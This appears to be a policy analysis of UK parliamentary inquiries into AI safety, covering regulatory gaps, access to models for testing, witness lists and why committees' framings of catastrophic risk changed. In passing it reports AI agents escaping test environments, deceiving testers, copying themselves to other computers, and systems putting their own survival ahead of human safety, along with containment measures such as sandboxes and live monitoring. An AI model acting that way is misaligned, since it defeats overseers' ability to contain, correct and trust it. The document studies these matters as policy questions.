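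5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. Nobody has the power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that cannot be reversed.
9. The rules on liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The first gap affects most of the others. According to Rough, ministers have taken AI safety to mean preventing or reducing any harm from AI, intended or not. This definition sets no limit, so an official with new powers would have no agreed point at which to use them. The committee thought the government, accountable to Parliament, should set that limit. At present, companies mostly set it when they choose whether to release a model.

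### Access to models, before and after release

AISI tests models because companies allow it to. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023, some before release and some after, all in "voluntary collaboration" with developers. This was a clear improvement on April 2024, when only Google DeepMind had reportedly given it early access. The committee accepted that cooperation had made the institute's work possible, but it wanted a legal right to access because cooperation does not guarantee that companies will share future models.

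Such a right would matter when a company refused access, which is most likely when the company is in a hurry or has reason to worry about what testers will find. The voluntary system is therefore weakest when the public most needs it. Narayan had told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that a law was unnecessary because no other country had such good access.

A better objection is that compulsion could damage the access Britain already has. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow, because it keeps Britain in touch with developments in the United States and China. Companies that talk freely to a scientific partner may say less to a body that can use the information against them. Parliament could reduce this problem by making access a legal minimum and keeping enforcement outside AISI. Jurisdiction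 would be harder to address, since the committee noted that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside Britain's legal reach. A right of access would depend on those firms wanting to sell in Britain, and a company could respond by launching there late or not at all.

Testing before release also misses what happens earlier. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan restated in April 2026 the policy that nearly all AI should be regulated where people use it. Inside a laboratory, the user is the developer, which may run a new model for months on its own research and computers before any customer sees it. The summer's incidents all happened at that stage. For now there is only advice, such as the guidance on AI agents that the National Cyber Security Centre published in August.

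The committee proposed controls on training and internal deployment, with "enforceable containment". The obvious candidates are the steps AISI took after its own incident. Narayan listed these as tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and stronger sandboxes, the sealed environments in which testers run software. If this good practice became compulsory, somebody could inspect whether it was being followed.

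A British law alone would do least to close this gap. It would directly affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and AISI, but a rule about conduct inside a laboratory would have little effect on one in California. DeepMind could fairly complain that it faced restrictions its rivals did not.

### Incident reports and the power to stop

The public learned about the summer's incidents because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed them. Narayan's statement does not indicate that developers were required to do so. The closest measure to a reporting law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would cover services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and managed IT providers.

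The Bill is about damage to those services, so it would probably not require a report if an agent deceived its testers or copied itself to another computer without disrupting anything. In September the committee asked the companies about such cases. Aviation regulators likewise collect reports of near misses, because these can reveal a fault before anyone dies.

Models under test often behave oddly, so a vague duty to report incidents would produce many trivial reports, while a narrow one would let companies argue that their incident fell outside it. A company that must report whatever it finds may also look less hard for problems. Protection for whistleblowers, the tenth gap, would help with that, since an employee who knew about an unreported escape could tell a regulator without losing their career.

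A full report achieves little if nobody can act on it. In February Narayan struggled to say which regulators could block a dangerous system before release. The committee was concerned about cases in which "public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI found that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon and the developer thought its safeguards adequate, AISI could argue, warn ministers or publish its findings, but the developer would decide whether to release the model.

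The committee wanted a power to restrict or halt deployment. A restriction might limit a model to approved users while its developer fixed a fault. The strongest measure MPs had asked for in 2024 was naming companies that denied access, although the Lords had already proposed powers to suspend releases and recall models. A mistaken halt would cost a company money and delay its customers, but ministers could reverse it, whereas some of the harms they feared would be permanent.

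The power would come too late for an open-weight model already in circulation, a problem the committee treated as a separate gap. An order against deployment might leave a company free to keep using the model internally. Without agreed thresholds, ministers could act too late or for political reasons, and companies would probably challenge their decisions in court.

### Five approaches and a convention

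The committee judged that no single law would be enough and proposed five approaches, each of which covers something the others miss.

| Approach | What it adds | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted laws and regulation | Clear rules for known risks | Dangers nobody has yet identified |
| A legal duty on developers to prevent harm | Responsibility for unforeseen dangers | Disputes over what a developer should have foreseen |
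| A digital rights framework | Protections and remedies for individuals | Harms too large for compensation |
| Criminal penalties for misusing models | Punishment for people who cause harm | Systems that act without anyone's malice |
| International cooperation and a convention | Some influence over developers abroad | Countries that refuse to join |

The limits in the last column follow from the nature of each approach, and the committee wrote that each had limitations if pursued alone. The digital rights framework brings data ethics into a report mostly about control. The duty to prevent harm departs furthest from the government's preference for waiting until it can name a specific danger, because it would require developers to look for dangers that nobody else had yet described. The committee asked ministers for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together, and said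 regulation must become more flexible to keep up.

The proposed convention on AI safety and security was still mostly an aim, and the report deals mainly with domestic measures for the short and medium term. Alongside it, the committee published a call for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. An agreement that both countries joined would cover the developers that British law cannot reach. It would also need a way to check what companies do inside their laboratories, because no government could do this from published documents alone.

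### What the government has said since

On 29 November AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who quoted the letter the next day to the Commons Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs. According to the transcript published by Byrne, the institute said that companies are using AI to build their next models and that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though this remains "highly uncertain". AISI also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

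Burnham proposed four principles as the basis of an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact": human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI for the public good. Byrne told him that they echoed the committee's report, and they do overlap with three of the gaps it identified. Independent checks correspond to the third gap, human control at every level to part of the fourth, and rapid reporting of incidents to the sixth.

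The main difference is whether companies would be compelled to comply. The Prime Minister's Office said Burnham had "asked" the companies to be transparent and was offering them AISI's expertise for independent evaluations. Its notice includes no legal right of access to models, no power to halt deployment and no protection for whistleblowers. The government did commit £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services, and Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

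Byrne pressed Burnham on whether companies would go along with this, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that his proposals came partly from conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought intervention was needed. Companies can want governments to intervene and still prefer to decide what outsiders see, so their support for the principles does not show whether they would accept the committee's rules.

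Ministers have promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will place stricter duties on organisations that AI-assisted attackers might target, with larger fines for those that fail to meet them. The bill does not require developers of frontier models to show that their systems are safe.

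## Whose evidence was heard, and what became of it

When MPs opened their AI safety inquiry in October 2026, they questioned four researchers, four company representatives and three officials, but nobody from a university. Ten years earlier, at the first Commons hearings on AI, academics had been the largest group.

### Counting the oral witnesses

Official witness lists allow a comparison of four of the six main inquiries. Each witness counts once per inquiry, under the job or organisation that matches the committee's list, and an organisation listed without a speaker's name counts as one witness. Academics include research institutes and professors who spoke for learned societies. Consultants, journalists, broadcasters and lawyers in private practice count as other business.

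| Type of witness | Commons, 2016 | Lords, 2017–18 | Human rights, 2025–26 | Safety, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 5 | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| AI companies | 1 | 19, with other business | 4 | 4 |
| Other business and professions | 2 | (counted above) | 4 | 0 |
| Civil society | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Regulators, government and public bodies | 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Former AI company staff and independent researchers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
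| Total | 12 | 57 | 24 | 11 |

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence listed most of its witnesses without job titles, so a few of the 57 could belong in different groups. The four former staff and independent researchers are all the witnesses the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed for its first panel of October 2026. Two of them had worked for OpenAI.

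Academics made up about two in five witnesses in the first two inquiries and about one in nine in the last two. The counts leave out the Commons inquiry into the governance of AI and the Lords inquiry into large language models, so they do not show when the change began. The safety figures cover only one afternoon of an inquiry that the committee intends to continue.

By contrast, the largest AI developers became more prominent as witnesses. The 57 witnesses of 2017 included IBM, SAP and Nvidia, but not Google, Microsoft, Facebook or Amazon. Google DeepMind sent written evidence to the Commons inquiry of 2016, and members of both committees visited it, but neither committee questioned it in public. UK Parliament lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among the witnesses to the language models inquiry in November 2023. A public hearing is better for accountability than a visit, because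 anyone can later compare a company's answers with what it did.

Civil society groups supplied a third of the witnesses on human rights but none at the first safety hearing. That hearing was therefore better suited to examining what happens inside laboratories than how AI affects people outside them.

### How witnesses were chosen

The 2016 lists suggest that sending written evidence was close to a condition of being invited to give oral evidence. Of the 12 people the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned, 11 had sent evidence themselves or belonged to an organisation that had. The exception was Maike Osborne, then listed as Michael, whose estimates of automation would have been hard for the committee to ignore. Privacy International similarly says that the human rights committee invited it to give oral evidence in 2025 after reading its submission.

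An open call therefore affects both the written evidence and who appears on the witness panel. It favours organisations with staff who watch for calls and have time to answer them. The safety committee made no open call before its first hearing, which removed that bias but left the choice of witnesses almost entirely to members and their staff.

Committees also depend on witnesses agreeing to attend. In a letter of 7 September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute (AISI), that after almost two months AISI had still not confirmed a meeting the committee had requested in July. The committee called the meeting "central" to the evidence it needed to conclude its workforce inquiry. AISI appeared before MPs five weeks later, in the safety inquiry. The delay can be at most part of the reason no workforce report had appeared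 by early November.

In *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament* (2018), the political scientist Marc Geddes compared the witnesses who gave oral evidence to Commons select committees in the 2013–14 session by sex, location and type of organisation. Roughly three-quarters were men, and committees relied heavily on people based in and around London. His data cover every subject the committees examined, so they provide a baseline for the AI inquiries.

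The first and last inquiries were at least as unbalanced by sex as his. The lists do not record sex, but going by names and biographies, ten of the 12 witnesses in 2016 were men, counting Osborne as a woman. In October 2026, nine of the 11 were men, and both women were senior civil servants. The human rights inquiry came close to an even split, but its hearings of 17 December 2025 divided by subject. Three women lawyers spoke about discrimination and redress, and then two men spoke about the future of AI.

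Witnesses' locations are harder to count, because an organisation's address may not be where its witness works. Four of the five academics in 2016 were at Oxford, Imperial College London or University College London, which fits Geddes's finding. In April 2026 Neil Lawrence of Cambridge told the Business and Trade Committee that universities in places such as Southampton and Glasgow received too little investment. He also said that academics are rewarded for publishing in *Nature* but not for helping local firms. These incentives probably also affect which academics a committee has heard of.

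### Witnesses who came back

Nick Bostrom's appearances suggest how much a committee's subject can limit what a witness tells it. He told the Lords nothing about extinction in 2017 but raised it explicitly nine months later, at an all-party panel on making AI safe. He had already made the argument in his 2014 book, so the subject of the meeting is a likelier explanation than a change of mind. He is not on the witness lists for the human rights inquiry or the first safety hearing.

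The question MPs asked explains less of the change in Osborne's evidence. In 2016 MPs asked directly about general-purpose AI, and Osborne called it very distant. In 2023 Osborne thought AI might match people this century. The two views are just about compatible, since something several decades away is distant but could still arrive this century. The warning of extinction was new, and MPs' questions did not prompt it, because Osborne and Michael Cohen had already raised existential risk in their submission. Osborne was an Oxford academic on both occasions, but by 2023 AI companies had begun to race one another.

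Of the returning witnesses, Wendy Hall changed her views on distant danger the least. In 2017 she found Bostrom's examples too negative. She appeared before the Lords in October 2023 with the computer scientist Muffy Calder and Jeremy Silver of Digital Catapult, and by then she thought policy had narrowed too far towards safety. In April 2026 she told the Business and Trade Committee that AI companies "seem to want it both ways", selling their products while warning of an existential threat. She compared Anthropic's caution over Mythos with OpenAI's claim in February 2019 that a language model was too dangerous to release.

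Hall's view of regulation changed. In 2026 she called the release of AI products "a wild west" and said it was like "running an experiment that we cannot undo". She considered AISI the best institute of its kind in the world. Her role had also changed. In 2017 she was co-chairing a review for ministers, and by 2026 she had served on a United Nations advisory body.

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used only part of Hall's evidence. It cited Hall's answers on testing to support exporting AI assurance, one paragraph before it warned about the pace of frontier AI. In the cited evidence, Hall supported the remedy but doubted the urgency.

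Rose Luckin, a specialist in AI and education at University College London, gave evidence in 2016 on a mixed panel with Osborne, Deloitte and Innovate UK. In 2017 the Lords put her on an education panel with Miles Berry and the writer Graham Brown-Martin. Her role was the same both times, but the larger committee could hold specialised panels. This made better use of her knowledge but gave her less chance to speak about AI in general.

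Karen Yeung spoke to the Lords in 2017 on a panel with Chris Reed, a law professor, and the barrister Jeremy Barnett. In 2025–26 she advised the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Michael Wooldridge, who appeared with Bostrom and Hall in 2017, advised the Lords on language models in 2023.

Advisers did not necessarily decide the outcomes of inquiries. Wooldridge doubted that general AI was near, and the committee he advised called concern about existential risk exaggerated. But Yeung, a lawyer, advised an inquiry that was mostly about discrimination and privacy, and it recommended a ban on superintelligence.

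Company representatives also return, though the subject changes. Rob Sherman of Meta appeared before the Lords on language models in 2023, the human rights committee in February 2026 and the safety committee that October. Computer Weekly reported that existential risk had already come up at the February session with Meta and Microsoft. Owen Larter represented Microsoft in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2026. These witnesses are well briefed and their jobs depend on presenting their employer's position, so it is useful to compare what a company told one committee with what it told the next.

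### Who was rarely heard

None of the 104 witnesses heard by the four sorted inquiries represented a trade union. In 2016 this was partly because unions did not come forward. The call for evidence asked about jobs first, but the published submissions, which include ones from manufacturers, universities and techUK, contain none from a union. The committee could still have invited a union witness. Inquiries devoted to work did hear from unions. The 2019 committee heard two union officials, and in July 2026 Adam Cantwell-Corn of the Trades Union Congress appeared before the Business and Trade Committee with Carl Frey, Anna Thomas and Baroness Lane-Fox. Even there, officials described the experience of call-centre staff and drivers, and no call-centre worker or driver was on the 2026 panel.

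None of the four lists describes a witness as someone harmed by an automated decision. Lawyers, regulators and campaigners spoke for such people. This is partly unavoidable, because many people never find out that an automated decision harmed them, and a lawyer who has seen many cases can describe patterns that a single claimant cannot. But claimants can describe what their appeal was like, how long it took and what it cost.

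At the first human rights hearing, David Leslie told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI depends on another missing group, the "ghost workers" who check systems for toxic content and whose labour is mostly hidden. He counted them as part of the chain of decisions that regulators should examine. The committee heard 22 more witnesses after that session, and none was listed as doing this work.

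The four inquiries also heard few witnesses from outside Britain and the United States, leaving aside the British arms of multinational firms. In 2017 the Lords held separate sessions with the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence and CIFAR, a Canadian research institute. The Lords language models inquiry heard from the German developer Aleph Alpha. In January 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard Iulian Serban of LawZero, which is based in Montreal.

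No Chinese organisation is on any of the four lists. This matters most for the safety committee, which is worried about open-weight models from Chinese developers and wants a convention that would need to include China to work well. MPs had heard about China's position at second hand in April 2026, when Hall, who works there a good deal, said China was "totally backing" the United Nations on AI governance while the United States opposed regulation. A Chinese researcher or diplomat might have had reasons to flatter China's record, but MPs could still have asked what China would let others inspect.

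In 2016, a group called Pupils 2 Parliament submitted written evidence from 61 primary school children. Hereward College, a Coventry college for disabled students, and several private individuals also sent submissions. MPs invited none of these contributors to a hearing, though their submissions are in the same published list as those from Google DeepMind and BAE Systems.

### Catastrophic risk under the five questions

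The same five checks can be applied to catastrophic risk in all six inquiries.

| Inquiry | In the questions set? | Heard? | Cited? | Recommendation? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons, 2016 | No | Yes, from Owen Cotton-Barratt | Barely, and mostly on other points | No | Nothing to accept |
| Lords, 2017–18 | No | Some misuse; hardly any loss of control | Superintelligence, as a problem of public perception | No | Nothing to accept |
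| Commons governance, 2022–24 | No | Yes, from Osborne and Cohen | Yes, as the view of "some people" | Indirect: say what would trigger a law | No AI Bill followed |
| Lords language models, 2023–24 | Not by name | Yes, from Stuart Russell | Yes, with a grading of dangers | Yes: mandatory tests and recall powers; monitoring for existential risk | No; ministers kept the voluntary approach |
| Human rights, 2025–26 | No | Yes, from Roman Yampolskiy | In a proposed prohibition, without a heading of its own | Yes: a ban on systems that could evade control | Ministers had refused a superintelligence ban; formal reply overdue |
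| Safety, 2026 | Yes, in questions published for companies | Yes, from Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes: legal access and a power to halt deployment | Reply due January 2027 |

Until 2026, it was witnesses and members who raised the subject, because committees had left it out of their published questions or only implied it. Raising it did not guarantee a recommendation. Cotton-Barratt put the case to MPs eight years before any of these committees asked for compulsory tests.

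The hardest entry to judge is whether the Lords heard about catastrophic risk in 2017. The committee invited Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, but he said little about how AI's future might go badly and nobody asked him about it, so the witness list alone could mislead.

Misuse makes the answer less clear, because it is also part of catastrophic risk. On 28 November 2017 Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute told the committee that he had seen no malicious software using AI on company networks. He expected states to develop such software first and others to have it within ten years. Viscount Ridley recalled "blood-curdling presentations" from 10 or 15 years before, which had predicted that viruses would make computing impossible. He said that had not happened, and asked whether there was a lesson in this or whether he was being "Panglossian". Briers replied that there were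 lessons, and gave some credit to government work on security and to companies such as Apple that patched their systems.

If he was right, the early warnings may have helped prevent the outcome they predicted, so their failure to come true is weak evidence against the next warning. Neither man was discussing mass death, though, so their exchange was not about catastrophe in the later inquiries' sense.

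Bostrom's institute and the Cambridge researchers who wrote with Simon Beard both explicitly raised the long-term danger in written evidence. If submissions counted equally with hearings, the entry would be a plain "yes". "Hardly" better describes what members discussed in public, because they did not question any witness about this evidence.

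## Why the framings changed

Existential risk researchers gave evidence to three select committees between 2014 and 2017, none of which adopted their view of the danger. By the autumn of 2026, two committees were asking ministers for bans or for a power to halt deployment, although the researchers' argument had changed much less than Parliament's response to it.

Five explanations are plausible. Dates help to choose between them, because a cause must come before its effect and should usually have a similar effect if it happens again.

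| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Advances in AI | Committees take loss of control more seriously soon after each leap in what machines can do |
| Scandals and incidents | A new worry follows a public failure and resembles it |
| Organised advocates | Committees take up a framing once its supporters organise |
| Leaning against ministers | Committees stress whatever the government of the day plays down |
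| Remit and chair | Committees with different subjects or leaders reach different conclusions at about the same time |

### Advances in AI

Advances in AI affected when Parliament discussed it. The Commons robotics inquiry opened a week after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and the Lords inquiry into language models opened seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Advances in AI had a limited effect on what members feared. MPs asked repeatedly about machines escaping control in 2016, but peers barely discussed it in 2017, although AI had improved. In 2021 a journalist told the Lords committee on extreme risks about GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but he was worried about disinformation. ChatGPT came too late to explain the most alarming testimony, because Maike Osborne and Michael Cohen wrote about existential risk in evidence due five days before its release. Its release probably did make members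 pay more attention to them.

*When Politicians Talk AI*, a study of legislatures in the United States, the EU, Singapore and Switzerland, found that discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, driven mainly by concerns about ethics and regulation. But American politicians emphasised defence, while those in Singapore linked AI to innovation and the workforce. ChatGPT reached both countries, so the technology alone cannot explain why their politicians framed AI differently.

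Parliamentarians sometimes reacted more to other people's warnings about AI than to the technology itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes how both Houses took up the concerns in a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in developing more powerful systems. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter when he argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe, rather than users having to prove they had been harmed.

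### Scandals and incidents

Scandals had their clearest effect on data ethics. Within weeks of the Cambridge Analytica story breaking in March 2018, ministers strengthened the Information Commissioner's powers. But the Lords AI committee had asked about consent and unexplainable systems the previous July, so the scandal reinforced a concern members already had. The exam-grading algorithm of 2020 was a larger failure in the UK, yet none of the main AI inquiries started from it, perhaps because ministers abandoned it within days.

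The incidents of summer 2026 are the strongest case of events changing how MPs saw the risks of AI. Seven MPs attended the Business and Trade Committee's last evidence session on AI and jobs on 8 July, which Liam Byrne chaired. Six of them, including Byrne, were still members when the committee published its safety report in November. In between, news broke that AI agents had escaped their test environments, and the committee's attention moved from adopting AI to containing it. The comparison is not perfect, because the committee had also taken on responsibility for science in the meantime.

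Some of the concern came before the incidents, so the incidents cannot explain all of it. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said his service had to think about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", though he added that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. According to the House of Lords Library, experts agreed at the time that existing systems could not undermine human control. The human rights committee heard its last evidence in February 2026, although it published its report after the summer.

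Andy Burnham's statement to MPs on 30 November 2026 only partly fits this explanation. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that the Prime Minister said the speed and nature of a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. That is misuse by people, but the principle he announced concerned human control over AI that improves itself. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and the AI Security Institute had warned him in a letter that clear evidence of self-improvement "may only become available once it is already under way". If the institute is right, a Parliament that waits for an incident will sometimes act too late.

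### What the early advocates asked for

The reports of 2016 and 2018 ignored the existential-risk researchers' main point. Lack of access does not explain this, because committees invited the researchers and cited them on other subjects. But the researchers asked legislators for very little. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Nick Bostrom had both told members that the long-term questions were not yet ready for legislation. Committees look for things to recommend, and the part of the institutes' 2016 submission that MPs used was its one concrete proposal, a Warnock-style commission.

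By 2025 ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, was offering parliamentarians demands they could put into a speech, letter or bill. It called for bans on dangerous capabilities and the deliberate development of superintelligence, a requirement that developers demonstrate safety before deployment, and licensing for advanced AI. The House of Lords Library reported that more than 100 parliamentarians supported the organisation by the end of that year.

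The campaign also had a grievance, because the government had still not introduced the binding rules that Labour promised in 2024. The Library's briefing cites a June 2025 *Guardian* report that ministers had dropped plans for a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session. In December the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that she was thinking about specific areas, "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".

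### The debates of December 2025 and January 2026

On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs debate without voting on the subject (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, restated the policy of regulating AI where people use it. He answered members' points about chatbots, health advice and British Sign Language, but would not say when a bill might appear (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The debate also covered discrimination. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, told him she knew of no British case about the kind of algorithmic bias she had raised, and doubted that the existing rules would produce any. Five days later, LabourList published an article on regulating superintelligence by Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who would later introduce the campaign's bill.

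Peers went further on 8 January 2026. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, said ControlAI had helped him prepare his speech, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and promote an international ban. Lord Goldsmith, another Conservative, suggested controlling the supply of advanced chips and asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms. Baroness Cass, who shared their fears, said she could drop some of her quotations because other speakers had used them. Shared briefings may partly explain this overlap, and they make the number of speeches a poor measure of how many members reached a view independently.

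Some speakers accepted the subject but described a different danger. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party), argued that AI would escape control because people "have designed systems in which no one is responsible". Her example was Britain's dependence on American suppliers, including the software company Palantir, which had been awarded a £240 million defence contract that week. Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence. She worried more that flood warnings and other services that relied on AI would fail in a power cut like the one that had just hit 45,000 households in Berlin. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted a new Warnock-style inquiry because AISI was studying what models do, but nobody was deciding what they should do.

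Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked ministers to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he too thanked ControlAI and said he was "no Luddite". He argued that countries had agreed to limit nuclear weapons during the Cold War and that nearly all of them had since ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Lord Clement-Jones, who in 2018 had chaired the committee that called AI's real risks "mundane", supported a prohibition until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely. He said he was still optimistic about AI but "increasingly alarmed about our trajectory". He mentioned a cyber-espionage operation of September 2025 that had used AI agents, and experiments in which systems put their own survival ahead of human safety. In his case, at least, advances and incidents seem to have mattered as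 well as the campaign.

The ten speakers other than the minister divided evenly. Those who doubted or opposed a moratorium had different reasons:

- Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because Donald Trump's administration would probably obstruct it.
- Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, thought it unenforceable and said that general AI was still at the lowest of five levels in a scale devised by Google DeepMind.
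- Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, objected to suppressing discovery, and asked how an overstretched Ofcom could regulate superintelligence.
- Lord Patel, a crossbencher, said moratoriums would not work and preferred measured regulation alongside other countries.
- Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would get there first if the West stopped.

Markham objected to a one-sided halt, but Hunt had asked for an international one. Markham also argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear programme, which would undermine a treaty as well. Goldsmith's point about chips is the best answer to him, since the largest training runs need scarce equipment and huge buildings that other countries can watch. That answer will weaken if developers learn to build the same systems with much less computing power.

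The doubters still wanted policy to change. Neville-Jones wanted companies to report what they were doing with AI. Tarassenko asked ministers to consult on requiring developers to open their models to AISI. What MPs recommended in *Guardrails for growth* that November was closer to these demands than to a moratorium.

Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, defended sector-by-sector regulation and voluntary testing. Ministers' other answers were hard to reconcile. On 26 January the government said that people still debated what superintelligence was and whether it could be achieved (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 3 February Lord Leong told Baroness Berger that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If a government thinks this is possible within four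 years, it has a reason to prepare, even if it also thinks it unlikely.

### The bill, the letter and the refusal

ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and published it on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel introduced it the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. He had already argued in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent system would be "a threat actor in its own right", not a weapon that any country could wield. Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that American lawmakers were also promoting a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

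The letter to Burnham followed on 11 September, asking him to back the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing". *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians among more than 70 signatories. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, signed alongside Goldsmith and the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster.

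The government refused to support the bill, saying it was not the right approach. Parliament had set its second reading for 13 November, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law because they get little time. Such bills can still draw attention to a subject.

*Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to open the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber on 19 November. He planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on "runaway machine intelligence". By then he could cite cases in which AI agents had breached government systems in Australia and the United States.

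The campaign's effect on committees is clearest in the human rights report, which proposed a ban six days after the chair, Sobel, introduced his bill. The safety committee did not ask for a ban, and Burnham's four principles do not include one. Only a small share of members of the two Houses signed the letter. The campaigners helped make loss of control a normal subject for debate, but MI5, AISI and the companies were also describing the same danger.

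### Leaning against ministers

Two reports seem to support this explanation. In February 2024, when ministers were proud of the Bletchley summit, a Lords committee told them to "rebalance towards boosting opportunities", in SCL's words. In September 2026, when ministers were promoting growth, the human rights committee told them to regulate.

There are several counterexamples. Three months after the Lords complained of too much focus on safety, MPs said the government's sector-by-sector approach was right, according to WiredGov. They also wanted more testing, so the two committees pushed the same government in different directions on safety that spring. In 2018 the Lords AI committee had supported a policy of ethical leadership that ministers had already announced.

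Ministers also share the main argument of the 2026 safety report, that adoption depends on trust. Leong had told peers in January that "Trust is what turns safety into growth", and Narayan made the same connection to a committee soon after returning from a summit in India (UK Parliament). MPs disagreed with ministers about how to earn that trust.

Some research supports a weaker version of this explanation. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including Britain's, made between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find 5,317 that connected AI with work and to record whether each described a threat or an opportunity. The model agreed with a human coder about which speeches were relevant 97.8% of the time. Governing parties were more likely to stress opportunity and opposition parties threat,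 even after allowing for ideology, country and year.

This pattern is hard to apply to committees. The study covers speeches in the main chambers, mostly of lower houses, and its results are descriptive. The chairs who criticised the government in 2024 and 2026 mostly belonged to the governing party. Baroness Stowell was a Conservative under Rishi Sunak, and Byrne and Sobel were Labour MPs under Burnham.

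Parties also divide differently over superintelligence than over AI's effect on jobs. Chueri and Törnberg found a left–right split over AI and work, in which conservative parties tended to welcome the technology and the radical left tended to favour restricting it. In the January debates, the Conservatives Fairfax and Goldsmith wanted a ban on superintelligence while their colleague Markham worried about one, and Labour's Hunt and Stevenson also disagreed with each other. The debates are a very small sample, and the speakers chose to attend, but the cause has supporters in every large party, so pressure from the opposition is a poor explanation for it.

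### Remit and chair

The two reports of autumn 2026, published nine weeks apart, reached different conclusions about the same systems. The human rights committee preferred bans and prior approval, while the business committee preferred access to models and a power to halt deployment. A committee on rights may find prohibitions natural, because some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. A committee on business has to show why restrictions would help companies, and Byrne's committee argued that safety was a condition of growth.

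The chairs' influence is harder to establish. Sobel was campaigning for a ban, but Lord Alton chaired the human rights hearings and the meeting that agreed the report. Byrne chaired his committee both when it asked about adoption in July and when it asked about containment in October. In both cases, the link between the committee's remit and the reasons it gave is clearer than the link between its chair and its choice of subject.

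A committee's remit had less effect on its view of risk in 2018 than in 2026. In 2018 the Lords AI committee and the Commons algorithms committee had different members, chairs and terms of reference, but both worried mainly about bias and unexplained decisions. Hardly anyone was offering committees a worked-out alternative view then. By 2026 members could choose between several, and their remits influenced which they chose.

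### Replacement or accumulation

Simple word counts cannot show whether a new framing replaced an old one. For *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the McKinsey Global Institute searched Hansard, including committee proceedings, for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" through 2020. It did not search for "AI", so the count would miss a member who used only the abbreviation. Such a count measures attention but cannot distinguish a speech about jobs from one about extinction.

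In the University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, Ajda Pretnar Žagar gathered 1,025 speeches from 2015 to July 2022 that mentioned AI, kept only the sentences containing the term, and used software to group them by wording. The number of groups was fixed at four, and they covered healthcare, data protection, Brexit and industry. More than 250 of the speeches were from 2018, the year of the Lords AI report, which suggests that an inquiry can itself prompt discussion.

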